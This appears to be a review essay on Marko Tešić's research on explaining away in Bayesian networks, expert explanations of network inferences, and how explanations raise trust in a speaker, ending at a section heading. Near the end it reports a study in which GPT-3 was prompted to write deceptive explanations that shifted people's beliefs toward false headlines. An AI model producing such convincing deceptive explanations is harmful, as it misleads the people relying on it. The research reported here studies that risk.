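# Marko Tešić's research on explanation in AI and how people judge explanations

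## Explanation, Bayesian networks and how people weigh competing causes

Marko Tešić is a cognitive scientist who studies how explanations affect people's beliefs. Psychologists and philosophers have long asked what makes an explanation good. The question now has practical importance because many AI systems recommend, classify or predict without showing how they reached the result. Researchers in explainable AI try to provide the missing reasons, partly so that people will accept these systems and partly to help them make informed decisions with them. Whether explanations have those effects depends on how people understand them. Tešić has studied how people weigh competing causes, how experts explain a statistical model's conclusions, how an explanation changes trust in whoever gives it, and how explanations of AI predictions change beliefs about what causes what.

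Most of this work starts from Tešić's doctoral thesis at Birkbeck, University of London. In *Explanation and argument*, Tešić (2020) argued for studying arguments and explanations together, since researchers had mostly treated them separately. Ulrike Hahn supervised the thesis, with David Lagnado as second supervisor. Tešić then held a Royal Academy of Engineering fellowship on how explanations of AI predictions affect beliefs. He is now a research associate at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where, according to its profile *Marko Tesic*, he studies the cognitive capabilities of AI and how they map onto the demands of human jobs.

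### Arguments, explanations and Bayes's rule

The sentence "the file won't compile because there is a bug in my code" can be an argument or an explanation. If nobody has tried to compile the file yet, it is an argument, because it gives a reason to expect failure. Once the file has failed, the same sentence is an explanation that helps someone understand a fact nobody disputes. Tešić uses this example to show how small the difference between arguments and explanations is, and then asks what the study of arguments can teach about explanations.

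He judges arguments by a standard that Hahn and the psychologist Mike Oaksford had developed. On this view a probability is a degree of belief, and an argument is strong to the degree that it should raise belief in its conclusion. Write h for the claim and e for the evidence or reason. Bayes's rule then gives the new probability of the claim:

P(h | e) = P(h) P(e | h) / [P(h) P(e | h) + P(not h) P(e | not h)]

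Here P(h) is the prior, the probability of the claim before the evidence, and P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of 0.2, then sees evidence that would appear 80 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. The probability of the claim should rise to 0.5. Tešić takes that final probability as the strength of the argument. The ratio of 80 to 20 is its force, which can be compared across claims with different priors.

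Tešić gives the two usual reasons for accepting this standard. Someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can face a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money, and someone who updates by Bayes's rule minimizes the inaccuracy of their beliefs.

Researchers use the word "explanation" for different things, and Tešić distinguishes these uses in three ways. First, an explanation of an outcome names the cause or factors behind a result, as when a doctor attributes a rash to a virus, while an explanation of reasoning shows how the evidence leads to the conclusion, as when the doctor tells the patient why the rash points to that virus. Second, an explanation can be a product, meaning the statement itself, or a process, meaning the mental activity of working it out. Third, it can remain in one person's mind or pass between an explainer and a listener. His experiments on competing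 causes deal with explanations of outcomes, as products, in one person's mind. A small study of experts examines explanations of reasoning, and a later set of experiments adds the listener's view of the explainer.

### Explaining away

A social worker sees bruises on a child and suspects abuse. She also knows that haemophilia, a rare blood disorder, causes bruises. The bruises make both possibilities more likely. If a medical examination rules out haemophilia, the probability of abuse rises further. If it shows that the child has haemophilia, the probability of abuse falls again, because the disorder is enough to account for the bruises. This fall in one cause's probability when another cause of the same effect turns out to be present is called explaining away. The probability of abuse does not fall to zero, and the American Academy of Pediatrics warns doctors that a bleeding disorder does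 not rule out abuse.

The example shows why Tešić thought this pattern was useful for studying explanation and argument together. The bruises are an argument for abuse, but haemophilia can also explain them, so finding it weakens the argument.

A Bayesian network makes the reasoning exact. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached, used to compute how evidence about some variables changes the probability of others. In this case, arrows run from abuse and from haemophilia to bruises. The network needs a prior probability for each cause, and the probability of bruises given both causes, each cause alone, and neither. No arrow joins the two causes, so learning about haemophilia changes the probability of abuse only once the bruises have been seen.

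Explaining away depends on the probabilities in the network as well as its diagram. It occurs only when the probability of the effect with both causes present, multiplied by its probability with neither, is smaller than the product of its probabilities with each cause alone. This condition can fail when the causes work much better together than apart, and finding one of them then makes the other more likely.

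The simplest case to calculate has two independent causes, each sufficient for the effect, and nothing else that can produce it. If each cause has prior probability p, the effect has probability 1 − (1 − p)², because it fails to occur only when both causes are absent. By Bayes's rule, each cause has probability 1/(2 − p) once the effect has occurred, which is about 0.56 for a prior of 0.2. If the other cause is then found to be present, the effect is no longer evidence for the first cause, because the other cause would have produced it alone. The first cause's probability therefore drops back to 0.2. With priors of 0.8, the probability rises only to about 0.83 before returning to 0.8, so experimenters who use causes with high priors have to detect a very small fall.

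### Two shortcuts

Psychologists had mostly found that people explain away too little, or not at all. Tešić suspected that the design of the experiments partly explained this. Many researchers neither stated the priors nor asked participants what priors they had assumed. In other experiments, participants took the causes to be correlated. He reworked a 2016 experiment by Rottman and Hastie in which each cause had a stated prior of 0.25. Participants nevertheless gave one cause a probability of 0.45 when the other was present and 0.35 when it was absent. Given those beliefs, the probability of a cause should be 0.54 after learning of the effect and 0.55 after also learning of the other cause. The participants' averages were 0.58 and 0.56, so they hardly explained away, which is close to what their own assumptions implied.

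In *Explaining away*, Liefgreen, Tešić and Lagnado (2018) tried to remove these problems, but people still explained away too little. Their wrong answers fell into two clusters, each of which seemed to reflect a strategy.

Tešić named one of them the diagnostic split. People reason that because the effect has occurred, one of the two causes must be responsible, so they give each a probability of 0.5. They forget that both causes may be present. When the priors were 0.2 and 0.1, some participants divided the total probability two to one and answered 0.67 and 0.33, but the correct figures are 0.71 and 0.36.

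Participants in the other cluster kept their estimates at the prior. They had not rushed, and they typically wrote that the story had fixed the probability of the cause, so later events should not change it. Tešić interpreted this as a different idea of what a probability is. Philosophers such as Karl Popper have treated probability as a propensity, a physical tendency of a set-up to produce a result. Suppose a coin has a one-in-five tendency to land heads, and a bulb lights if this coin or another one lands heads. On the propensity view, the probability of heads stays at one in five after the bulb lights, because the bulb does not change the coin's tendency. Somebody who treats probability as a degree of belief would revise it, because the lit bulb is evidence about how the coin landed.

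Here is how the shortcuts compare with the correct answers in the simple case with equal priors.

| Prior of each cause | Correct, once the effect is known | Diagnostic split | Staying at the prior | Correct, once the other cause is known too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

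Splitting the probability between the causes works well when causes are rare, because two rare causes seldom occur together and it is nearly right to assume that only one is present. When causes are common, observing the effect should change one's estimates little, so keeping the original estimates works well.

### What participants did

Tešić tested both ideas in three experiments with online participants. *The propensity interpretation of probability and diagnostic split in explaining away* (Tešić, Liefgreen and Lagnado, 2020, *Cognitive Psychology*) reports the first and third. In all three experiments, each cause always produced the effect, and the effect never occurred without a cause. Participants read the prior probabilities of the causes, repeated them back, and confirmed that the causes were independent. After learning that the effect had occurred, they said whether the probability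 of each cause had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and then gave a number.

Experiment 1 had 453 participants, of whom 386 repeated the priors correctly. It used priors of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7 and three stories. In the first, two machines toss coins and a bulb lights if either coin lands heads. In the second, balls drawn from two containers go into a circuit, and a copper ball lights the bulb. In the third, Helen drinks wine at a dinner party only if Michael or Tom brings some. Tešić expected the propensity reading to be strongest for the coins, where the probability belongs to a physical device, and weakest for the dinner party, where it is only the host's guess.

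Even with a margin of two percentage points, no participant in the low-prior group gave the correct probability for both causes after learning of the effect, and 6.6 per cent did so in the medium group and 2.6 per cent in the high group. Among those who had the priors right, half of the low-prior group answered 0.5 for both causes, compared with 13.6 per cent of the high-prior group, for whom this meant going down from 0.7. Staying at the prior accounted for 60.8 per cent of answers with the coins, 50 per cent with the balls and 44.6 per cent with the dinner party. Answering 0.5 and staying at the prior together accounted for 78 per cent of the errors.

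That total needs care because splitting and staying give the same answer when the priors are 0.5. The medium group's answers therefore don't show which one people did, and including them inflates the number of people who seem to think in propensities. Experiment 2 avoids this problem because all its participants had priors of 0.2 and 0.1, which 208 of the 263 repeated correctly. Of those 208, 47 per cent split, and about two in five of the splitters followed the two-to-one ratio of the priors. The share who stayed at the priors was 40.3 per cent for the coins, 26.9 per cent for the balls and 12.5 per cent for the dinner party. Only the difference between the coins and the dinner party was statistically reliable, but it was large, and a general reluctance to change one's mind would not explain it.

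The answers of 0.5 might still have meant "don't know", since people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Experiment 3 added a third cause, so that splitting the probability equally would give 0.33. Of its 119 participants, 100 repeated the priors correctly. Among those 100, 34 per cent of the people given priors of 0.2 answered 0.33 for every cause, which is hard to explain as "don't know", so some people do split the probability. Under 4 per cent of those given priors of 0.5 did the same, where splitting meant lowering the probability of each cause. But in the comparable group of Experiment 1, half had answered 0.5, which is more than the 34 per cent who split here, so some of the earlier answers may have meant "don't know".

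In Experiment 1, more than half of each group gave the correct probability for one cause once they learned that the other was present, but only 20 to 36 per cent said that the probability had gone down, as it should in explaining away. The correct answer in this set-up is the prior. Among participants who had repeated the priors correctly, 200 of the 286 correct answers came from people who had been giving the prior all along, so these people had the right number without having explained anything away.

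### Bad reasoning or a good approximation?

Tešić concludes that people who reason in these ways are approximately rational most of the time. In the two-cause case with equal priors, splitting comes within 0.1 of the correct answer when the prior is below about 0.33, and staying put does so when the prior is above about 0.63. Someone who used each strategy in its own range would be within 0.1 for roughly two thirds of all possible priors.

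Part of the evidence supports him. People mostly refused to split when it would have lowered a probability, which is when splitting is least accurate. With priors of 0.7, few people split, and splitting gives an error of 0.27, compared with 0.07 for leaving the probability unchanged.

The problem is worse when priors are low. In Experiment 2, 57 of the 208 participants stayed at their priors, answering 0.2 when the correct answer was 0.71. The two-thirds figure also weights every prior from 0 to 1 equally, but the priors of the causes people reason about are probably not spread evenly. Tešić cites an earlier study in which participants assumed a prior of 0.23 on average. If most causes are rare, splitting is more accurate than the two-thirds figure suggests, and staying at the prior is much less accurate. A social worker who stays at the prior treats the bruises as no evidence of abuse, while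 one who splits is off by about 0.06 when both priors are 0.2.

Participants who do not change their estimate may be reasoning correctly about a different question. If "probability" means the coin's tendency to land Heads, one in five is correct before and after the bulb lights. But the experimenters asked, "What do you now think is the probability that Coin 1 landed Heads?", which concerns what to believe about a toss that has already happened. It seems fairer to say that these participants misread the question than that they could not reason, though either way the evidence does not change their beliefs.

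Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining away, augmentation, and the assumption of independence*, suggest other reasons for weak explaining away. People may assume that the causes interact, or the correct change may be too small to matter to them. Experiment 1 fits the second suggestion quite well. When the correct fall in probability was 0.36, 36 per cent of participants correctly said that the probability had gone down, compared with about 20 per cent when the correct fall was 0.07.

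### Less tidy causes

Real causes are seldom like the coins and the bulb. Haemophilia does not always produce visible bruises, and a fall in the playground can produce them without haemophilia or abuse. Two later experiments in Tešić's thesis used causes that sometimes fail. In Experiment 4, 271 people judged whether rain or a sprinkler had wetted a lawn and a house wall. After the first piece of evidence, 38 per cent gave answers that added up to 1, as the diagnostic split predicts, but only 7 per cent stayed at the priors throughout. The task was hard. Only 61 participants answered all ten comprehension questions correctly, and a model that predicted 0.5 for every answer fitted the data better than the Bayesian network did. Experiment 5, with 120 people, replaced the numbers with phrases such as "almost always". The share whose answers added up to 1 fell to 17 per cent, and the share who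 stayed at the priors fell to 4 per cent. Whether people knew from the start that a second effect was possible or heard of it only later made no detectable difference in either experiment.

So the propensity reading may apply mainly to devices with fixed odds and reliable mechanisms, as Tešić suggests. However, the later experiments changed the story, the number of effects and the reliability of the causes all at once, so they cannot separate the influence of each. He also notes that all his participants read the probabilities in a text, and that people who learn from experience how common a cause is may hold to that figure less firmly. In the first three experiments, the question about the direction of change reminded participants of the figure they had given earlier, which could also have made them hold to it more firmly.

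The largest gap is that Experiments 4 and 5 did not test explaining away. Participants judged only how the effects bear on the causes and were never told that one of the causes was present. When causes can fail to produce the effect, learning that one cause is present should leave the probability of the other somewhat above its prior. An explaining-away experiment with such causes could therefore distinguish people who explain away correctly from people who never changed their estimate from the prior.

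## How experts explain the conclusion of a Bayesian network

Anyone who has to act on a probability that a computer has worked out from a Bayesian network wants an explanation of the reasoning behind it. For example, haemophilia explains a child's bruises, but a social worker may also ask why the diagnosis should make them less suspicious of abuse, and how much less. Programmers can already make a computer write explanations of this reasoning, but Tešić objects that these may be accurate without being good explanations.

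### An accurate explanation that misses the difficulty

His example comes from BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi), a project to build software that groups of intelligence analysts could use to turn an argument into a Bayesian network. One test case involves someone called the Spider. Three people report that the Spider is in a certain facility, and a fourth says the Spider is not there. Two of the first three may be spies.

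BARD's explanation program works from the evidence towards the claim. It treats each arrow as a causal link, traces every path from a report to the claim, and calculates how much each piece of evidence moves the claim's probability. It then sorts the evidence into items with the most impact, items that add nothing given the rest, and items that shift the probability in the opposite direction. It writes the result in English using stock phrases and rules for combining them. According to the project's overview paper, *BARD* (2020), analysts see a short summary whenever the probabilities change and can click through to a longer version.

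Tešić points out two weaknesses in the program. First, it can only handle evidence that the analyst treats as certain. If an analyst raises the probability that some logs are true from 0.46 to 0.95, the program cannot calculate what difference that makes. The more serious weakness is that its explanations are not aimed at what people find hard. People struggle most when variables interact, as the experiments on explaining away showed. He is perhaps a little harsh here, since *BARD* describes notes in the longer version that point out interactions between pieces of evidence. But the project team had only checked, on 17 problems, that the program wrote satisfactory English, not whether its explanations helped analysts reach better answers.

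### What philosophy offers a programmer

*Explanation in AI systems* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) draws on the philosophy of science for guidance on what makes an explanation good. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that to explain something is to deduce it from laws of nature and particular facts. For example, the laws of gravity and a planet's earlier position and velocity explain where the planet is now, and the same deduction could have predicted its position.

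This account has trouble with unlikely events. A storm and an open field explain why lightning struck someone, though nobody would have predicted the strike. The account also has trouble with the direction of explanation. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the position of the sun, and that explains the shadow. One can also deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

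Causal accounts explain the flagpole example easily, because the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. Bayesian networks fit these accounts well because their arrows can stand for causes, while the calculations still run in both directions. Bas van Fraassen added that an explanation depends on the contrast the questioner has in mind. "Why did the dog bury the bone?" may mean why the dog and not some other animal, why it buried the bone and didn't eat it, or why it chose the bone over the ball. A program can't determine from the network which of these a user meant.

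Philosophers also list virtues that make some explanations better than others. An explanation has explanatory power if it makes the outcome less surprising. It unifies if it covers many different phenomena, as Maxwell's theory covers both electricity and magnetism. It is coherent if its parts fit together and it fits what we already believe. It is simple if it needs few causes or few extra assumptions.

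A programmer can't do much with this list. Even simplicity has two definitions, and an explanation with fewer causes may need more assumptions. Coherence depends on the reader's beliefs, which the program has no information about. Philosophers still disagree about whether probability theory can capture the virtues. The virtues also mostly apply to explanations of outcomes, so they help little in choosing between two explanations of the same reasoning. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, have since developed a formal theory of causal explanation in which the virtues follow from how people communicate. The theory may eventually give programmers something to compute, though someone would still have to extend it from causes to reasoning.

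### Three experts and a wet lawn

For *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks* (2020), Tešić and Hahn collected explanations from three experts, in computer science, cognitive psychology and philosophy, who had between 5 and 40 years' experience with these networks. The experts received four well-known networks with 4 to 18 variables. Three were about familiar things (a wet lawn, a chest clinic and a car that won't start), and the fourth was abstract, with letters for variables. In each of 35 questions, the experts were given some evidence and had to say how it changed the probability of another variable, and why. They returned 83 of a possible 105 answers.

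A question about a wet lawn shows the difficulty the experts faced. In the network, rain or a sprinkler can wet our grass, and either can wet a nearby wall, though the sprinkler is much more likely to. The probability of rain starts at 20 per cent. It rises to 32.26 per cent if our grass is wet, but falls to 10.77 per cent, below its starting value, if the wall is wet too.

One expert explained the fall in the probability of rain by saying that the wet grass makes rain more likely, but the wet wall makes it much more likely that the sprinkler was on. The sprinkler then lowers the probability of rain, through explaining away, by more than the wet wall raises it.

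A 20 per cent probability of rain means odds of 0.25, or one to four. The wet grass nearly doubles the odds, to 0.48, and the wet wall then cuts them to about 0.12. So once we know that the grass is wet, a wet wall is about four times as likely without rain as with it. A program that sorted the evidence by impact would correctly list the grass in favour of rain and the wall against it. The sprinkler explains how a wet wall can be evidence against rain, but the list would leave it out because nobody has observed it.

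### What the answers had in common

A fourth expert compared the answers and found that they differed more in presentation than in substance. In the abstract network, for example, C has a probability of 0.75 if A and B are both true or both false, and 0.25 otherwise. B is as likely to be true as false, so learning that A is true leaves the probability of C at 0.5. One answer described this in words as two possibilities that cancel out, another used equations, and a third worked through the numbers. This suggests that programmers can decide the content of an explanation first and then vary its form to suit the reader.

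I would not put too much weight on the agreement, however.

Tešić and Hahn chose these networks partly because the experts had probably explained them many times before, so the experts may have been repeating a standard account. The experts also gave 48 of a possible 51 answers for the lawn and the clinic, but only 35 of 54 for the car and the abstract network.

All three experts relied heavily on causes, and often singled out the most probable one. They did this much more for the lawn, the clinic and the car than for the abstract network, where they tended to write about probabilities. A program should therefore use causal language where the arrows stand for causes, and explain how the other variables bear on the main cause. But when software learns a network from data, an arrow may mean only that two variables are statistically related, and "because" would then mislead the reader.

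The experts also described what would have happened otherwise. To explain why the wall had probably stayed dry, one said that the sprinkler would be likely to wet it, whereas rain would more often leave it dry. This is an example of van Fraassen's contrast, and it suggests that a program should compare what we would expect from each possible cause, especially when two causes compete.

Finally, the experts left some variables out of their explanations, and Tešić thinks the Markov blanket describes how they chose. The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Once we know the state of everything in the blanket, nothing else in the network can change the variable's probability. In the chest-clinic network, the blanket of lung cancer contains smoking, tuberculosis, and a variable that is true if the patient has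 either disease. It leaves out the patient's travel history, which matters only through tuberculosis. Tešić suggests that the Markov blanket could give "simplicity" a definite meaning for Bayesian networks.

An explanation cannot be limited to the variables in the Markov blanket, because the evidence often lies outside it. A chest X-ray is not in the blanket of lung cancer, yet it may be the reason the doctor suspects cancer. The experts handled this by following the evidence step by step. One went from a car that would not start to an engine that would not crank, then to a faulty starter system, and then to a dead battery. A well-designed program would do the same, and at each step mention any other cause that changes the conclusion.

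### Do these explanations help anyone else?

The case study shows what experts write, but nobody tested whether their explanations helped a reader. Experts may not be good judges of that. *Argument and Explanation* (Hahn and Tešić, 2023) describes the "illusion of explanatory depth", the finding that people struggle to explain everyday systems and find their own explanations more convincing than they should.

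Other researchers have tested step-by-step explanations on users. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) describe a program that finds the most important paths from the evidence to the conclusion and puts each step into words. For example, an abnormal X-ray makes it "strongly more likely" that the patient has tuberculosis or cancer, and since the patient does not have tuberculosis, lung cancer becomes strongly more likely too. They asked 25 people with backgrounds in computing or engineering to compare this method with a bare statement of the change in probability and with an older method that sorts evidence by whether it supports the change. Participants rated how well each helped them understand on a five-point scale, giving the path method 4.1, the bare statement 3.24 and the sorting method 3.15. Some could not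 see why the sorting method disregarded certain evidence. These results favour following paths, as the experts did, over the sorting that makes up part of BARD's output. However, the path method is only approximate, with an average error of between 0.07 and 0.14 when Sevilla and colleagues used the paths to estimate the network's probabilities.

Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025) then tested the method on a wider audience in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*. They recruited 124 people online, most with little experience of Bayesian networks, and gave them a short introduction and a five-question quiz. Participants then read about an accident in which the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment cost about $10,000. The network raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8 to 55.3 per cent. Participants rated this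 prediction first without an explanation and then with one. Most of the 88 people in the final analysis agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust.

Several features of the study weaken these results. Babakov and colleagues removed 25 people for scoring below four on the quiz, so the ratings leave out those who had understood least. Everyone saw the explanation second, and there was no comparison group. The questions also changed between the two screens, so the increase in trust is participants' own report rather than a difference between two measurements. The introduction left out reasoning between competing causes because it might be too hard for the public, although Tešić expects people to need most help with it.

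The written comments are more useful for a designer. Participants wanted to know how much each fact had contributed and why the program had chosen those paths. Some noticed that the text described a step as weak while the diagram showed a large change. This happened because the text described one path at a time, but the diagram showed the result of all the evidence together. The expert who explained the wet lawn had avoided this problem by giving the probability of rain after the first piece of evidence as well as at the end.

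The experts' use of alternatives remains largely untested. Sevilla and colleagues wrote templates for it, which first state the usual conclusion and then how the other evidence changes it, but they left these out of their user test. *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021) provides some indirect support. Most participants in its survey found scenario-based explanations the easiest to understand after the network itself, but the survey's example had been designed for the scenario method. Participants also did better with a diagram and short, precise text than with long sentences, whereas some people in the car-accident study said that the detailed text had helped them most. Henrion and Druzdzel anticipated such differences in *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (1990) and advised giving users control over the style and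 length of an explanation. BARD's short summary, with a longer version available, is a simple way to do that.

### Neural networks and language models

Much of the experts' advice depends on having a Bayesian network, whose variables have names that people recognise and whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. The internal units of a neural network usually have no such names, so they provide no ready-made path to describe and no useful Markov blanket to select from. Programs that explain image classifiers often highlight the pixels that mattered most. Tešić regards this as an explanation of the outcome, because it doesn't show why those pixels mattered. The advice to compare alternatives is easier to apply to neural networks, because one can change an input and see what the system does.

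Language models can write connected prose like the experts', and people like it. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, participants rated explanations written by a language model above highlighted words on all six measures of quality, mostly by a wide margin. But people can prefer an explanation for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) compared people's ratings of models' written reasoning with how consistently that reasoning led different models to the same answer, and with how often the answer was correct. The ratings followed consistency more closely than accuracy, although the comparison covered only four combinations of models. A fluent explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer, whereas an explanation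 of a Bayesian network can be checked against the network's calculation.

Hahn and Tešić argue that user studies need a standard for what should convince a reasonable person, because otherwise they record only what happened to convince the participants. A Bayesian network provides one. Someone who accepts the wet-lawn network and has understood the explanation should put the probability of rain at about 11 per cent, and researchers could ask participants for their own estimates and compare them with that figure. Neither Sevilla and colleagues nor Babakov and colleagues made this kind of comparison. For most questions that people ask a language model, there is no agreed figure to compare their estimates with.

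## How an explanation changes trust in the person or system that gives it

A doctor who explains why a rash points to a particular virus seems to know more than one who only names the virus, and a patient may believe the diagnosis partly for that reason. Babakov and colleagues' study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether explanations increase trust. Tešić and Hahn's *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (2023) reports five experiments that compared people who received an explanation with people who did not. The first four are also in Tešić's thesis. Tešić and Hahn added the fifth for the journal, and it changes one of the conclusions.

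### Dave and the Black Death

In one scenario, Dave and Jimmy belong to a research group that studies pandemics. Jimmy asks how the Black Death ended, and Dave answers that it subsided mostly through quarantines. For half of the participants the conversation stops there, but for the other half Jimmy asks "How so?" Dave then explains that people avoided infected individuals, rats and fleas, that the uninfected mostly stayed at home, and that those with money fled to the country.

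Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that quarantines ended the Black Death and how reliable they thought Dave was on the subject. Four more scenarios dealt with China's population growth under the one-child policy, how medical staff catch Ebola, Swiss neutrality in the Second World War, and how vaccines build immunity.

Experiment 1 left out the speakers and presented each claim with or without an explanation. Its 130 participants had an average confidence of 58.9 without an explanation and 70.0 with one. Experiment 2 used the dialogues, with 52 people. Confidence was 51.0 without an explanation and 61.7 with one, and perceived reliability was 45.0 without and 58.4 with. The two ratings were closely correlated, but this may have been only because people had copied one answer into the other, so each of the 121 people in Experiment 3 answered just one of the questions.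 Confidence was again higher with an explanation (69.6 against 53.8), as was perceived reliability (62.7 against 52.5).

It is less clear which feature of the explanations persuaded people. Those who received one also read more text and learned more facts, and no group read extra text of the same length that explained nothing. Later experiments with language models found that length alone can persuade.

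### Does trust produce belief, or belief trust?

Tešić and Hahn suggest that much of the explanation's effect on confidence comes from making Dave seem reliable, which leads people to believe what he says. Their evidence is a mediation analysis, which tests whether an effect shrinks after controlling for a possible intermediate step. When they controlled for perceived reliability in Experiment 2, the explanation no longer had a detectable effect on confidence. They estimated that perceived reliability accounted for about 90 per cent of the overall effect.

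A model that the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003 shows how reliability could have this effect. In the model, a reliable source asserts a claim if it is true and never if it is false. An unreliable source ignores the truth and asserts the claim with a fixed probability, a. Write r for the probability that the source is reliable and h for the claim. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of the claim once the source has asserted it:

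P(h | assertion) = P(h) [r + a(1 − r)] / [P(h) r + a(1 − r)]

Suppose the claim has a prior of 0.5 and an unreliable source would assert it half the time. If r is 0.3, the source will assert the claim with probability 0.65 if it is true (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) and 0.35 if it is false (0.7 × 0.5), so the listener's belief should rise to 0.65. If an explanation raises r to 0.5, belief should rise to 0.75. In this calculation, Dave's explanation raises belief only by making him seem more reliable, without adding evidence about the plague. Bovens and Hartmann's model doesn't include explanations. Tešić and Hahn propose adding them, and present the extended model's predictions as conjecture.

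In the same model, belief in a claim can also raise trust in its source. The probability that the source is reliable, given that it has made the claim, is P(h) r / [P(h) r + a(1 − r)]. In the example with r at 0.3, this probability stays at 0.3. It would rise to 0.41 if the listener had already thought the claim 80 per cent likely, because a reliable source would then be more likely than an unreliable one to make the claim.

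Some participants seem to have judged the speaker reliable because they found his claim plausible. In Experiment 3, 30 people rated the reliability of a speaker talking about vaccines without hearing his explanation. Eleven of them wrote that his claim agreed with what they already knew, and they gave him an average rating of 86. An explanation may therefore make a claim more plausible, which may then make the speaker look more reliable. The mediation analysis cannot rule this out, because participants gave both ratings after reading the whole conversation. Experiment 3 shows only that they had not simply copied their answer from one rating to the other.

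### Novices and experts

Tešić and Hahn varied the explainer's expertise to find out whether reliability affects confidence. In the novice version of the Black Death scenario, Dave is a high-school student working on a project. In the expert version, he is a senior researcher at an institute for global health. Experiment 4 had 161 participants and Experiment 5 had 959. Average confidence in the claims was as follows.

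| Explainer | Experiment 4, no explanation | Experiment 4, explanation | Experiment 5, no explanation | Experiment 5, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 48.5 | 60.5 | 49.0 | 60.3 |
| Expert | 67.3 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 70.0 |

People believed experts more than novices, and believed both more when they gave an explanation. In Experiment 4, the explanation raised belief by 12 points for a novice and 6 for an expert. Tešić concluded in the thesis that the effect disappears when the explainer is highly reliable, because only the 12-point increase was statistically significant. But supporting that conclusion requires testing whether the two increases differ from each other, and in Experiment 4 the difference between them was not significant (p = .28).

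The journal article corrects this. Tešić and Hahn calculated that they needed about 240 people in each group to detect such a difference, and Experiment 4 had about 40. Experiment 5 had the larger groups, and the explanation helped both novices and experts, but it helped novices reliably more (p = .003). Experts start nearer the top of the scale, but that does not fully explain the difference. If one converts the averages to odds, an explanation multiplied the odds by about 1.6 for a novice and 1.3 for an expert.

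The results for experts also cast doubt on the figure of 90 per cent. According to the thesis, an explanation in Experiment 4 raised the novice's perceived reliability from 44.0 to 53.1, but the expert's only from 71.8 to 73.5. In the worked example above, a rise of 1.7 points in reliability would increase belief by less than one point. Yet an expert's explanation raised confidence by 6 points in Experiment 4 and by 5.2 in the much larger Experiment 5. Some of the effect probably comes directly from the explanation's content.

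Tešić and Hahn add that a novice who explains a claim can be about as convincing as an expert who merely asserts it. This is roughly right for confidence in the claim, which averaged 60.3 for the novice and 64.8 for the expert in Experiment 5. It does not hold for perceived reliability, where the novice remained almost 19 points behind the expert in Experiment 4.

All of these explanations were good. People in an earlier study had rated them between 5.1 and 6.4 out of 7 on average, so the experiments did not test whether people discount bad explanations. Tešić and Hahn expect that a poor explanation might lower both confidence and perceived reliability. But they also discuss a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues, in which non-experts found bad explanations more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience. They suggest the neuroscience may have made readers think an expert was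 speaking.

### When the explainer is an AI system

In the thesis, Tešić predicted that good explanations would increase people's trust in an AI system, most of all where trust was low to begin with, but said this still had to be tested with AI. A direct test would copy Experiment 5 by telling some users that a system is usually right and others that it is often wrong, then giving half of each group an explanation. The studies below did not run this test, but they measured whether the extra confidence was deserved, which Tešić and Hahn did not. When researchers know which of a system's outputs are wrong, they can measure overreliance, meaning how often people accept a wrong output.

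In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 1,192 people to rate 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then received feedback from an AI system, half of which was wrong, and could revise their ratings. Some participants received only a label, "true" or "false", and others also received an explanation. The researchers generated the explanations by prompting GPT-3, an early language model, to complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because...".

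The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), reports results only for the 589 people who judged headlines. Leaving out the trivia items may have improved the paper, because the preprint's example of one is mislabelled. A plane's black box is bright orange, but the preprint labels the statement "the black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive.

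A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, but this comparison is weaker evidence of their power, because honest feedback can't change a person's rating much if they have already judged the headline correctly.

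These results do not clearly support Tešić's prediction. People who said they trusted AI were more easily misled by a bare label, but trust did not detectably change the additional effect of an explanation. However, participants reported their trust after the task, so their answers may have reflected the feedback they had just received. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation, although Tešić and Hahn's comments on vaccines might suggest that knowledge would protect them. Deceptive explanations had a weaker effect when they did not logically support the label, with people's belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower.

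A system can also mislead people without anyone intending it to. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, so Tešić and Hahn's experiments needed a control for length.

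Steyvers and colleagues also found a partial remedy. The probability a language model assigns to its answer is a fair indication of whether the answer is right. When the researchers matched the explanation's wording to that probability, using less certain language for less probable answers, people became better at judging which answers to believe.

### Explanations of right and wrong answers

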